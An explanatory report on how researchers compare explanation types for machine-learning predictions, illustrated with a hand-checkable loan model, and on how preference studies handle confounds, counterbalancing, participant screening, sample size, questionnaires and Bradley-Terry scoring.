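# Which Model Explanations People Prefer, and How Preference Is Measured

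## What kinds of explanation do people compare?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases how to produce an output, called a prediction, for new ones. The facts it takes in about a case are called features. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and debts as features and predict whether the applicant will repay. If the bank grants or refuses the loan based on the prediction, it amounts to a decision. Many accurate models are too large for anyone to trace how they get from features to prediction, and researchers call them black boxes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines explainable AI (XAI) as the field that works on explaining what AI models predict.

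Explainable AI (XAI) software can explain the same decision in several forms, and a number of experiments ask people which they prefer. Most of these experiments use two distinctions. The first is between global and local explanations. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model globally interpretable when a person can follow the reasoning behind every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when a person can follow only the reasons for one decision. A global explanation therefore describes how the model behaves across all cases, and a local explanation describes one decision. The second distinction is between rules, meaning if-then statements or a decision tree, and feature weights, meaning a list or chart of how much each feature counts.

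### One refused loan

An invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, shows what the forms look like:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts − missed payments

Income and debts are in units of 10,000, and the bank approves any score of 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 3, debts of 1 and two missed payments scores 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, so the bank refuses the application.

The shortest global explanation is the list of weights: income +2, debts −3, missed payments −1. The model is a weighted sum, so this list and the cut-off of 2 describe it completely. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. However, the size of each weight depends on the units. If the bank recorded money in thousands, the weight on debts would shrink to −0.3 and missed payments would seem to matter more than debts,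 even though the model's decisions would stay the same.

Local feature weights need a point of comparison. Take an average applicant with an income of 4, debts of 1 and no missed payments, who scores 5. Each feature then contributes its weight times the difference between the refused applicant's value and the average:

- income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- debts: −3 × (1 − 1) = 0
- missed payments: −1 × (2 − 0) = −2

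The contributions add up to −4, the gap between 5 and 1. Debts carry the largest weight in the model but contribute nothing to this refusal, because the applicant owes the average amount. A global chart and a local chart of the same model can therefore rank different features first and both be correct.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, gives these three numbers for a linear model with independent features. It produces one number per feature for a single prediction, and the numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. In a more complicated model, a feature's effect depends on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages the effect over every order in which the features could be added.

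*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) a year earlier. LIME also produces a short list of weighted features for one prediction, but uses a different method. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

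A local rule can also explain the refusal: if income is at most 3, debts are at least 1 and missed payments are at least 2, refuse. Nobody who meets all three conditions can score above 1, so the rule never fails where it applies. If any one condition is removed, it can fail. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) named such rules in *Anchors*. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case at hand, that nearly guarantees the same prediction wherever the conditions hold. They require 95% precision and, among the rules that reach it, favour the one that applies to the most cases. For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, one of their anchors was that a FICO credit score of 649 or lower leads to a prediction of "bad loan".

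An anchor states the conditions under which it applies and gives no information about other cases. Local weights also apply only to some cases, but they don't show the reader which ones. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", so a reader who assumes the same weight applies in "not good" will wrongly predict the model's classification.

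A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, without describing how the model works. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored 2 and received the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They also use a refused loan as their example, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and £45,000 would have been enough. By their definition, a counterfactual should ideally change the values as little as possible. The applicant with two missed payments would also have passed with an income of 3.5, or with debts a third lower, but it is unclear which change is smallest because there is no natural way to compare a missed payment with 5,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several counterfactuals may often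 help more than a single closest one, and that it matters whether a person can change the feature at all, as they might with income but not with a payment already missed.

An example explanation is another case. The bank could show the applicant an earlier file with an income of 3.2, debts of 1.2 and two missed payments, which scored 0.8 and was refused. The applicant then has to work out what the two files have in common. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes examples as popular and easy to produce, but cites research in which the examples misled people because the training data covered some kinds of case much better than others.

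Finally, the bank could write to the applicant, "Your income is below that of our average applicant, and you have missed two payments." A written explanation can give the same information as any other form, so in an experiment it may differ from a chart only in using words. It can also be a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no useful information, such as "We refused your application on the basis of our assessment."

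### Rules, weights and fidelity

A rule can explain a single case or the whole model. One global rule for the loan model is to refuse applicants whose debts are at least 1 and whose income is at most 3, and to approve everyone else. This rule is shorter than the local rule above and gives the right answer for the refused applicant, but it is only an approximation. If the same applicant had a clean payment record, the score would rise to 3 and the bank would approve the loan, but the rule would still lead to a refusal. The rule also wrongly approves someone with an income of 4, debts of 2 and one missed payment, whose score is only 1.

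Fidelity is the measure of how often an explanation agrees with the model it explains. For a model that sorts cases into classes, it is a simple fraction:

fidelity = test cases on which explanation and model agree ÷ all test cases

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model, even when the model is wrong. If the model rejects reliable borrowers, for example, a faithful explanation has to reproduce that mistake.

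Software can build global rules automatically. A surrogate decision tree is a small tree of yes-or-no questions that imitates a complex model as a whole. As Guidotti and colleagues explain, each path from the top of a tree to one of its end points is an if-then rule, so the tree can be read as a set of rules. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, grow the tree by generating new inputs, running the complex model on them and training the tree on the outputs. Their trees matched the original model closely on some problems and less closely on others. On the mountain car benchmark, where a controller must drive a car up a hill, the tree's action matched the controller's 81.3% of the time.

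*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes matching a model's predictions from matching the way it reaches them. A rule can match every prediction and still leave out something the model uses. Suppose that, among this bank's applicants, everyone with low income and debts had also missed two payments, and everyone else scored at least 2. The two-condition rule would then reproduce every decision without mentioning missed payments, which the model uses.

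The loan model now has an explanation for each combination of scope and form:

| | Feature weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Global | income +2, debts −3, missed payments −1 | refuse if debts are at least 1 and income is at most 3; otherwise approve (the form of a surrogate tree) |
| Local | income −2, debts 0, missed payments −2 (the form of SHAP and LIME) | refuse if income is at most 3, debts at least 1 and missed payments at least 2 (the form of an anchor) |

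Researchers have compared rules with weights for both global and local explanations. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compare a global decision tree with a global set of linear weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts LIME, a local linear model, with anchors, which are local rules. Scope (global or local) and form (rules or weights) are easy to confuse because the best-known weight methods are local and the best-known rule sets are global. An experiment that compares a surrogate tree with a LIME chart changes both, so if people prefer the tree, either could be the reason.

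### Four different outcomes

A study also has to choose what to measure, because "which explanation is better" can mean at least four things. Preference is which explanation people would rather have. Perceived understanding is how well they think they understand the model, usually reported on a rating scale. Actual understanding is how well they do on a test, such as forward simulation, in which they predict the model's decisions. Trust is their confidence in the model or their willingness to act on its predictions.

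The two-condition loan rule shows how these can differ. People may like it because it is short, and feel that they now know how the bank decides. But anyone who follows the rule will wrongly predict that the bank refuses the applicant with the clean payment record. People's trust in the model could go up or down whether or not they have understood it.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. They separated subjective from objective measures of understanding. This distinction is useful because explanations tended to raise people's sense of understanding, while the effects on tested understanding were mixed. Their scheme has no separate category for preference; the closest measure is satisfaction, which they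 place under usability.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) found similar results more recently in *Perceived System Predictability*. They developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," and gave it to 200 people who worked with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how accurately people predicted its output. When the program was made more random, people predicted it less well but did not find it any less predictable. People who found the program more predictable still tended to predict it better, while trust was associated with worse predictions.

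Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. For example, an applicant may accept one refusal as fair but still doubt the system that made it. Mohseni and colleagues found that researchers measure trust through interviews and questionnaires, and by observing whether people comply with the system. High trust on either kind of measure is a good result only if the model is trustworthy.

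Many studies cover only some of the four outcomes. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), a study of explanations that a language model writes for XAI charts, measures perceived understanding and perceived trust, both of which are reports of how people feel. Mohseni and colleagues relay a warning that relying on human judgement alone may leave developers with explanations that persuade rather than inform, because people tend to favour simplified ones. The two-condition loan rule could be such an explanation, since it is simple because it leaves out missed payments.

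## How is a fair comparison set up?

Suppose the bank wants to know whether applicants prefer the two-condition rule or a chart of their own feature weights. It has to decide whom to ask, what task to give them, how to write and draw the two explanations, and whether to show each person both. Such studies are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 128 papers, or 0.7% of the literature it covered, tested their explanations on people.

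### Participants and tasks

Nearly half of the experiments reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recruited non-experts through crowdsourcing sites, where members of the public do short tasks for pay. Researchers can recruit large numbers of people this way more easily than they can recruit doctors or loan officers. But these participants may have little in common with the people who would receive the explanations. For example, in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues compared explanations of a model that predicts heart disease in patients aged 60 and over, but about 82% of their participants were between 18 and 30.

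Participants' prior knowledge also matters. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) points out that people with a background in AI or computing may have seen importance scores before, and that studies have repeatedly found such people respond differently to explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis. It also recommends using objective indicators of knowledge, because most studies only ask participants to rate themselves.

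People can answer questions from what they already know about the subject instead of from the explanation. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed people SHAP charts of predicted house prices and asked what would happen to a prediction if one feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value shows what the feature's present value contributed, not what a change would do. But 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime must mean cheaper houses. Rawshan and colleagues guarded against this by calling their model's predictions "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of, say, "poisonous" and "edible". However, neutral labels give participants no reason to care about the decision.

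Most studies also ask people to imagine a decision. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) used short invented cases about people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. Inventing the cases let the researchers test kinds of explanation that companies had hardly begun to use. But only about a quarter of the online participants had ever applied for a loan, and an imagined refusal has no consequences and allows no appeal. People's reactions to the outcome can also hide the effect of the explanation. The researchers dropped a case about passengers removed from an overbooked flight because almost everyone in an earlier lab study found it so unfair that the ratings were uninformative.

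Using real decisions would make the study realistic, but the bank cannot refuse loans at random for an experiment, so applicants who received different decisions would also differ in income, debts and probably mood.

### Matching the explanations

The hardest part is making the explanations differ only in type. Explanation types usually also differ in length, number of features, wording, graphics and fidelity. These differences can be confounds, meaning that they vary along with the difference under study. In the loan example, the counterfactual is one sentence about one feature, while the local weights are three numbers about three features. If applicants preferred the counterfactual, they might value knowing what to change or just like short explanations.

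Wording and graphics are the easiest features to match across explanations. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, how much each input would have to change, the most similar past case, and statistics for people of the same age, gender or income. Earlier work had presented these variously as text, graphs and bullet points, so Binns and colleagues wrote all four as plain text. They still list the remaining differences in length and format as a possible confound. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) instead holds the type constant and varies the presentation, showing counterfactuals as a table to some people and as a graph to others.

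The bank could even out the number of features by offering three counterfactuals, one for each feature, so that the applicant reads about the same three features in both explanations. But the applicant would then have three changes to choose from, and people may like having options. The content would also still differ, since debts contribute 0 in the list of weights, yet paying off a third of them would have secured the loan. Cutting the list of weights down to the most important feature works no better, because income and missed payments tie at −2.

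Size is also hard to match when comparing rules with weights. Rawshan and colleagues paired a decision tree two questions deep with a set of three weights. A tree of that depth contains at most three questions, so the two look about equally large on the page. However, a reader working through one case answers only two of the tree's questions, whereas using the weights means combining all three.

Researchers cannot always match the length of two explanations without changing the type of one. For the easier half of their comparison, Sivaprasad and colleagues built local and global explanations from trees of similar structure, with decision paths of equal length. The global explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction, and cutting it to one rule would have made it a local explanation. The local one gave only the patient's own rule, so participants still rated the global one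 as wordier.

Fidelity is the confound that readers of a study are least likely to notice. The loan model's global weights reproduce every decision, but the two-condition rule gets some wrong. If people predicted the bank's decisions better with the weights, the reason might be the weights' accuracy rather than their form. Researchers can pick test cases on which both explanations agree with the model equally often, as Rawshan and colleagues did when they fixed the agreement at 90%. This is fair to both forms within the experiment, but it removes a difference that people would meet in real use. It also has no clear equivalent for counterfactuals and examples, which don't predict other cases, or for anchors outside their conditions.

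Researchers can instead leave the differences in and compare explanations as the software produces them. A company choosing between two products may want this comparison, but it cannot learn from it which property people liked.

### The same weights drawn three ways

Collaris and colleagues ran two experiments with 546 people to test how much the drawing alone matters. They trained a model on house prices in Boston, used SHAP to explain its predictions for two houses, and drew the SHAP values in three ways. In the bar chart, each feature has a bar that points right if the feature raised the predicted price and left if it lowered it. In the waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ends, so the reader can trace the price from the average prediction to the final one. The force plot puts all the features on a single line, with those that raised the price on one side and those that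 lowered it on the other.

All three charts use the same numbers. The waterfall and force plots also show how the numbers add up, while readers of the bar chart have to work that out themselves. The researchers therefore expected the more elaborate charts to work better.

In the first experiment, each of 267 people saw two of the three charts, one per house, and answered nine questions about each. Two basic questions were about which features mattered most, four were about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three were about the combined effect of several features. Participants then rated how informative the chart was on a five-point scale. The table shows the chance that a typical participant answers correctly, calculated from the published regression coefficients and averaged over both viewing orders.

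| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Raises or lowers the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect | 49% | 56% | 40% |

On the basic questions, the force plot roughly halved the odds of a correct answer compared with the bar chart (odds ratio 0.48, 95% interval about 0.32 to 0.72). Across all nine questions, people scored about 6 percentage points lower with the force plot than with the bar chart, and they also rated it as less informative. People did slightly better with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, but the differences were not statistically significant, even on the questions about combined effects, which the waterfall plot should have made easier.

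The force plot is horizontal and the other two charts are vertical, so its layout, rather than the idea of pushing forces, may explain its disadvantage. In the second experiment, with 279 people, Collaris and colleagues redrew the force plot with the price-raising features on the right and made the waterfall plot read from top to bottom. Scores hardly changed. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the evidence that it had shrunk was weak. The researchers tentatively recommend the bar chart.

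The way explanations were drawn therefore had a modest effect, which came from one chart, but it is still large enough to distort a comparison of explanation types. If people prefer a written rule to a force plot, the reason may be only that they dislike force plots. Collaris and colleagues tested people's understanding and measured how informative they found the charts, but did not ask which chart they preferred.

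### Control conditions

A study needs a control group that gets no explanation, because comparing two explanations cannot show whether either is worth having. The control group should otherwise have the same experience, including the same amount of time. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), some participants could discuss an explanation with a chatbot, while the control group had a 15-minute timer in place of the chat.

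Even so, people who receive an explanation may pay more attention simply because they have something extra to look at. A placebic explanation controls for this. One experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) trained three groups of people to predict how a model classifies images. One group saw an explanation with each training image, and another saw only the image. The third saw the image with a map of the parts that stand out to the eye, which gives no information about the model. If the real explanation helps no more than this map, the benefit did not come from its content. Rong and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in only about half of the papers that compared them with no explanation or a placebic one.

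A placebic explanation can also be one of the options in a forced choice. If many applicants chose it over a list of actual reasons, either they were not reading or they cared about something other than the information.

A weak rival makes the researchers' favoured explanation look good. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* describes papers that asked people to choose between the researchers' own method and a clearly worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

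### One type each, or all of them?

In a between-participant design, each person sees one explanation type and the researchers compare groups. In a within-participant design, each person sees several types and the researchers compare that person's answers across types.

The advantage of the within-participant design is that it cancels out differences between people. Some participants give everything a 4 out of 5 and others give everything a 2, which blurs a comparison between groups but not a comparison within one person. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, and ratings vary equally for both types, then

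people needed within ÷ people needed between = (1 − r) ÷ 2

When the correlation between each participant's scores in the two conditions is r = 0.5, a within-participant study needs about a quarter as many people as a between-participant study. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation (80% power), a between-participant study needs about 126 people and a within-participant study about 32.

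When people see several explanations, each one changes how they respond to the next. An applicant who has studied the list of weights already knows which features matter before seeing the rule. *CoAX* (2026), an experiment on how well people predict a model's decisions, showed each person only one explanation type to avoid such learning. People may also tire, or judge later explanations against the first.

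Counterbalancing is the usual remedy. Half the participants see the rule first and the other half see the weights first. Three types can appear in six orders and five types in 120, so researchers with many types use a selection of orders in which each type appears equally often in each position. Collaris and colleagues limited the number of orders by showing each person only two charts. With three pairs of charts, two chart orders and two house orders, their experiment had 12 versions. Without counterbalancing, researchers can't separate the effect of position from the effect of type. The heart-disease study had this problem because everyone saw the SHAP explanation first.

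Counterbalancing works if practice helps every type equally, but not if the effect depends on which type came before. For example, people did worse with the force plot on questions about combined effects when it was their first chart, but not when they had already worked with one of the others. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first explanation each person saw, though this discards half of their data.

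The usual size of order effects is unclear. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) found only small ones among 713 people who corrected an AI system through its explanations, but it varied the order of the system's outputs, not the order of explanation types.

Whether a study finds a difference between explanation styles can depend on whether each participant sees one style or all of them. Binns and colleagues tested their four styles both ways. In the between-participant experiment, 325 people saw either one style throughout or no explanation, with 65 people in each group. The style had little effect on how just they found the decisions, apart from two significant differences. In the within-participant experiment, 65 people saw all four styles side by side, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned down the same applicant. Here the style affected ratings of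 whether the process was fair and whether the computer had considered appropriate factors, for both loans and insurance.

Each style had 65 raters in both experiments, so group size does not explain the contrast. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly stop noticing it and attend to the facts of the case, while direct comparison makes the differences stand out.

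*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which preferences between other kinds of options changed depending on whether people judged them together or one at a time. In an example from Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee proposes that people who judge an option alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. Someone reading a single model explanation can easily see that it is long or untidy, but it is much harder to see whether it leaves something out, so completeness may count for more when people compare two.

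Trying both options can also change people's minds. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people who had labelled videos with AI help thought it made the work easier. After also doing the work by hand, they preferred the manual method in several respects, even though they performed better with the AI. That study compared ways of working, not explanations, but a questionnaire about explanations could have the same problem.

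The right design depends on the purpose. A between-participant study imitates the situation of a refused applicant well, since the applicant normally gets one explanation and never sees the alternatives. A within-participant study is closer to the situation of a developer choosing what to build or a borrower comparing lenders, who sees several. A forced choice between explanation types is always a within-participant measure, and the type most people choose may make no difference to people who see it alone.

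### Screening

Researchers who recruit online often exclude people who answer carelessly or fail a test on how to read the explanations. Attention checks may remove few people, as in Collaris and colleagues' first experiment, which lost 17 of 284. Comprehension tests can remove many more. *CoAX* excluded 165 people and kept 335, and Rawshan and colleagues' rules-or-weights experiment excluded 300 and kept 340.

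Screening out participants who cannot read the chart is reasonable, because they add mostly noise. But the results then apply only to people who can learn to read such explanations from a short tutorial. If almost half of those who try cannot learn this, a bank that sends the same chart to every applicant should expect worse results than the experiment found.

Screening can also bias the comparison. For example, 100 people might be assigned to rules and 100 to weights, with each group tested on its own explanation. If 50 pass the test on rules and 80 pass the test on weights, only the most capable half of the rules group remains, and rules will look better than they are. The bank can avoid this by giving everyone the same test before assigning them to groups, or by also reporting the results for everyone it assigned.

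### Preregistration and sample size

Researchers can steer a result, intentionally or not, through decisions such as whom to exclude. Preregistration limits this by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they collect data. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), a preregistered study, excluded people who admitted to answering at random, failed an attention check or responded implausibly fast. This removed 46% of the participants, cutting the sample from 1,401 to 759. Readers would have good reason to be suspicious if the researchers had written those rules after seeing the answers.

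Comparing many explanation types also raises the risk of a false alarm. Five types form ten pairs. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.5% for each of the ten pairs. Sivaprasad and colleagues ran 45 tests, with nine comparisons on each of five measures. They applied a corrected threshold of 0.01 and marked the results that also passed 0.001. Correcting for all 45 tests would require a threshold of about 0.001 (0.05 divided by 45), so the marked results are less likely to be false alarms.

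Researchers should base the number of participants on the smallest difference they want to detect. Peters and Carman reviewed 220 explainable AI user studies published between 2012 and 2022 and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs. Yet 68% of all the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general.

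More recent studies show how much the required sample size depends on the assumed effect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a medium effect, aimed for 80% power and arrived at 318 people in six groups. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* assumed a much smaller effect, aimed for 95% power and needed 750 people.

For the bank's question the calculation is short. Each person sees the rule and the weights and picks one. If people have no preference overall, the choices split evenly, and the bank wants to be able to detect a true split of 60:40. The method in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, uses the normal distribution as an approximation. With a 5% false-alarm rate (which gives the 1.96) and 80% power (which gives the 0.84), the number of people is

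n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

An exact test needs a few more people. With only 50, the bank would detect a true 60:40 split about a quarter of the time, and would usually conclude that it had found no preference. If half of the people it recruits are likely to fail the screening, it has to start with nearly 400.

The number of people needed rises quickly with the number of explanation types. With three types, each of the three pairs needs about 259 people after the Bonferroni correction, or 777 in all if everyone makes a single choice. With five types, each of the ten pairs needs about 330 people, or 3,300 in all. Researchers can recruit fewer people by asking each one for several choices, but one person's choices tend to be similar, so ten choices from one person give less information than one choice from each of ten people.

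## What are participants asked, and how do answers become a ranking?

The bank must now decide what to ask its participants about the explanations. The applicant from the loan example could give different answers to "Which do you prefer?", "Which would be more useful to the customer?" and "Which helps you understand the model?" They might prefer the counterfactual because it tells them what to change. They might think the local weights are more useful to customers in general, since a missed payment stays on the record and some people care more about why a decision was made than how to change it. The global weights would help them most to understand the model, because they could use those weights to work out any decision.

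The questions also differ in whether an answer can be wrong. People can hardly be wrong about what they prefer, but they can misjudge what other customers find useful or how well they themselves understand the model.

### Question forms

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, asked about preference and explanation separately. They showed 88 machine-learning practitioners a news article and a language model's summary of it, with the parts of the article that had most influenced the summary highlighted. One part of the survey compared two ways of measuring influence, both of which alter parts of the article. One then measures the probability the model still assigns to its original summary, and the other measures how close in meaning the new summary is to the original. The participants answered "which one is better at explaining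 how the language model generated the summary?" and then "which one do you prefer?"

When the highlighting came from a method based on LIME, 48 people said the meaning-based version was better at explaining, but 55 preferred it. The two questions appeared next to each other, which probably encouraged people to give the same answer to both, so the results might have differed more if separate groups had answered them. Participants saw the highlighting but not the inside of the model, so they could not check which version explained it better and could only judge how faithful the highlighting looked. The researchers' automated tests had not found the meaning-based version to be more faithful.

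Both questions had a third answer, "They are identical", so each is a very short comparative scale. A longer scale might run from "the rule is much better" through "no difference" to "the weights are much better", and would also record how strong the preference is. On an agreement scale, participants instead see one explanation and rate how much they agree with a statement about it, such as "this explanation is satisfying".

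Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked participants whether the highlighting was too spread out or too concentrated, on a seven-point scale where 4 was ideal. The average ratings were close to 4, which the researchers took as a sign that the highlighting was about right. But the average could also be 4 if half the participants found the highlighting too spread out and half found it too concentrated.

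A forced choice has no middle option. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) showed people two groups of photographs and two lists of words, and asked which list "better represents what the images in group A have" and those in group B lack. The question was about accuracy, so people could pick a list even if they found it ugly or tedious. In a ranking, participants put several explanations in order. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) asked students to order four explanations from most to least helpful for understanding a model's prediction.

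Open questions don't produce a ranking, but they can help explain one. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of counterfactuals for refused loans and asked which was more acceptable to them and why. Some picked a counterfactual only because the other demanded an implausibly large change. Forced-choice results alone can't distinguish these picks from ones people made because they liked the counterfactual.

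### Two standard questionnaires

Many researchers use a ready-made set of agreement questions instead of writing their own. One such set is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Participants rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"): that they understand from the explanation how the system works, and that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so by that definition the scale measures perceived understanding, and preference only indirectly.

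The evidence that the scale works is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different statements rise and fall together. A high value suggests that the statements measure something in common, but it doesn't identify what that is.

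They then tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse, partly irrelevant and in places wrong. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The published scale has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. Even a clear result would have shown only that the scale separates correct explanations from partly wrong ones, whereas the bank wants to compare two reasonable explanations.

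Later versions also differ from the original. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the paper, lists seven statements and omits the one about trust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) says the scale has eight statements but lists the same seven. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses all eight but changes "useful to my goals" to "useful for the intended goals", so participants judge the explanation against someone else's goals. Total scores from these studies are not directly comparable.

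*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents the System Causability Scale, which has ten statements, also rated from 1 to 5. Five cover the participant's own understanding, including whether they understood the explanations in the context of their work, needed no support, found that the explanations helped them understand causality, could use them with what they already knew, and needed no further references such as medical guidelines. The other five cover whether the data included all relevant known causes, the participant could change the level of detail, the explanations were consistent, they arrived promptly, and most people would learn to understand them quickly.

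The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. It runs from 0.2 to 1, so it is not a percentage, and someone who answers "neutral" throughout gives a score of 0.6. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor, whose ratings of a tool for estimating the risk of heart disease added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The paper does not test whether the scale measures what it should. In 2025, *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* reported an Italian translation. Experts judged how necessary each statement was and rejected the one about most people learning quickly, which left nine.

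A fuller validation would test the questionnaire on a large sample and use factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people answer in similar ways. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) did this with 1,440 people for a scale on how understandable a model's input features are. Factor analysis matters because researchers can misjudge what a questionnaire measures. They had assumed that the usability questionnaire on which Holzinger and colleagues modelled their scale measured one thing, but factor analysis found that it measured two, usability and learnability.

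Some of the causability statements would not help the bank compare the rule and the chart. Both explain the same model and would arrive equally fast, so the statements about the data and about promptness should get the same ratings for each and dilute any difference in the total. *Measures for explainable AI* also objects that the scale mixes the explanation's quality with the user's satisfaction.

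### Why a rating is not a choice

In *APOLLO* (2024), a study of software that explains its warnings about phishing emails, participants saw four kinds of warnings and rated each on the causability scale. Researchers can compare the average scores, but participants didn't have to choose one warning over another.

Average ratings and choices can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose three applicants rate the loan rule 5, 3 and 3, and the counterfactual 2, 4 and 4. The rule has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33, but two of the three would choose the counterfactual. The orders differ because only the average counts how strongly the first applicant feels. However, the average is only meaningful if the steps on the scale are equal. Holzinger and colleagues warn that they may not be, since the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" could be larger or smaller than the step from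 "neutral" to "agree".

A total score can also hide why someone chose an explanation. On the satisfaction scale, the full list of weights could beat the counterfactual on detail, completeness and accuracy, and lose only on usefulness to the applicant's goals. If the applicant cares mainly about getting the loan, the usefulness statement should outweigh the other three, but the scale counts all statements equally. Neither ratings nor choices show whether the explanation improves people's performance, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) criticises the field for relying heavily on subjective measures.

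### From choices to scores

With only two explanation types, the share of people who choose each one is the whole result. With more types, researchers usually want a single ranking, and many use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each type i a positive strength s_i and assumes that the odds of i beating j are the ratio of their strengths:

P(i beats j) ÷ P(j beats i) = s_i ÷ s_j

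In a forced choice one of the two must win, so the probabilities add up to 1, and therefore

P(i beats j) = s_i ÷ (s_i + s_j)

It is convenient to write each strength as exp(b_i), where b_i is a score that can be negative:

P(i beats j) = exp(b_i) ÷ (exp(b_i) + exp(b_j))

The logarithm of the odds is then b_i − b_j. If two types have the same score, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

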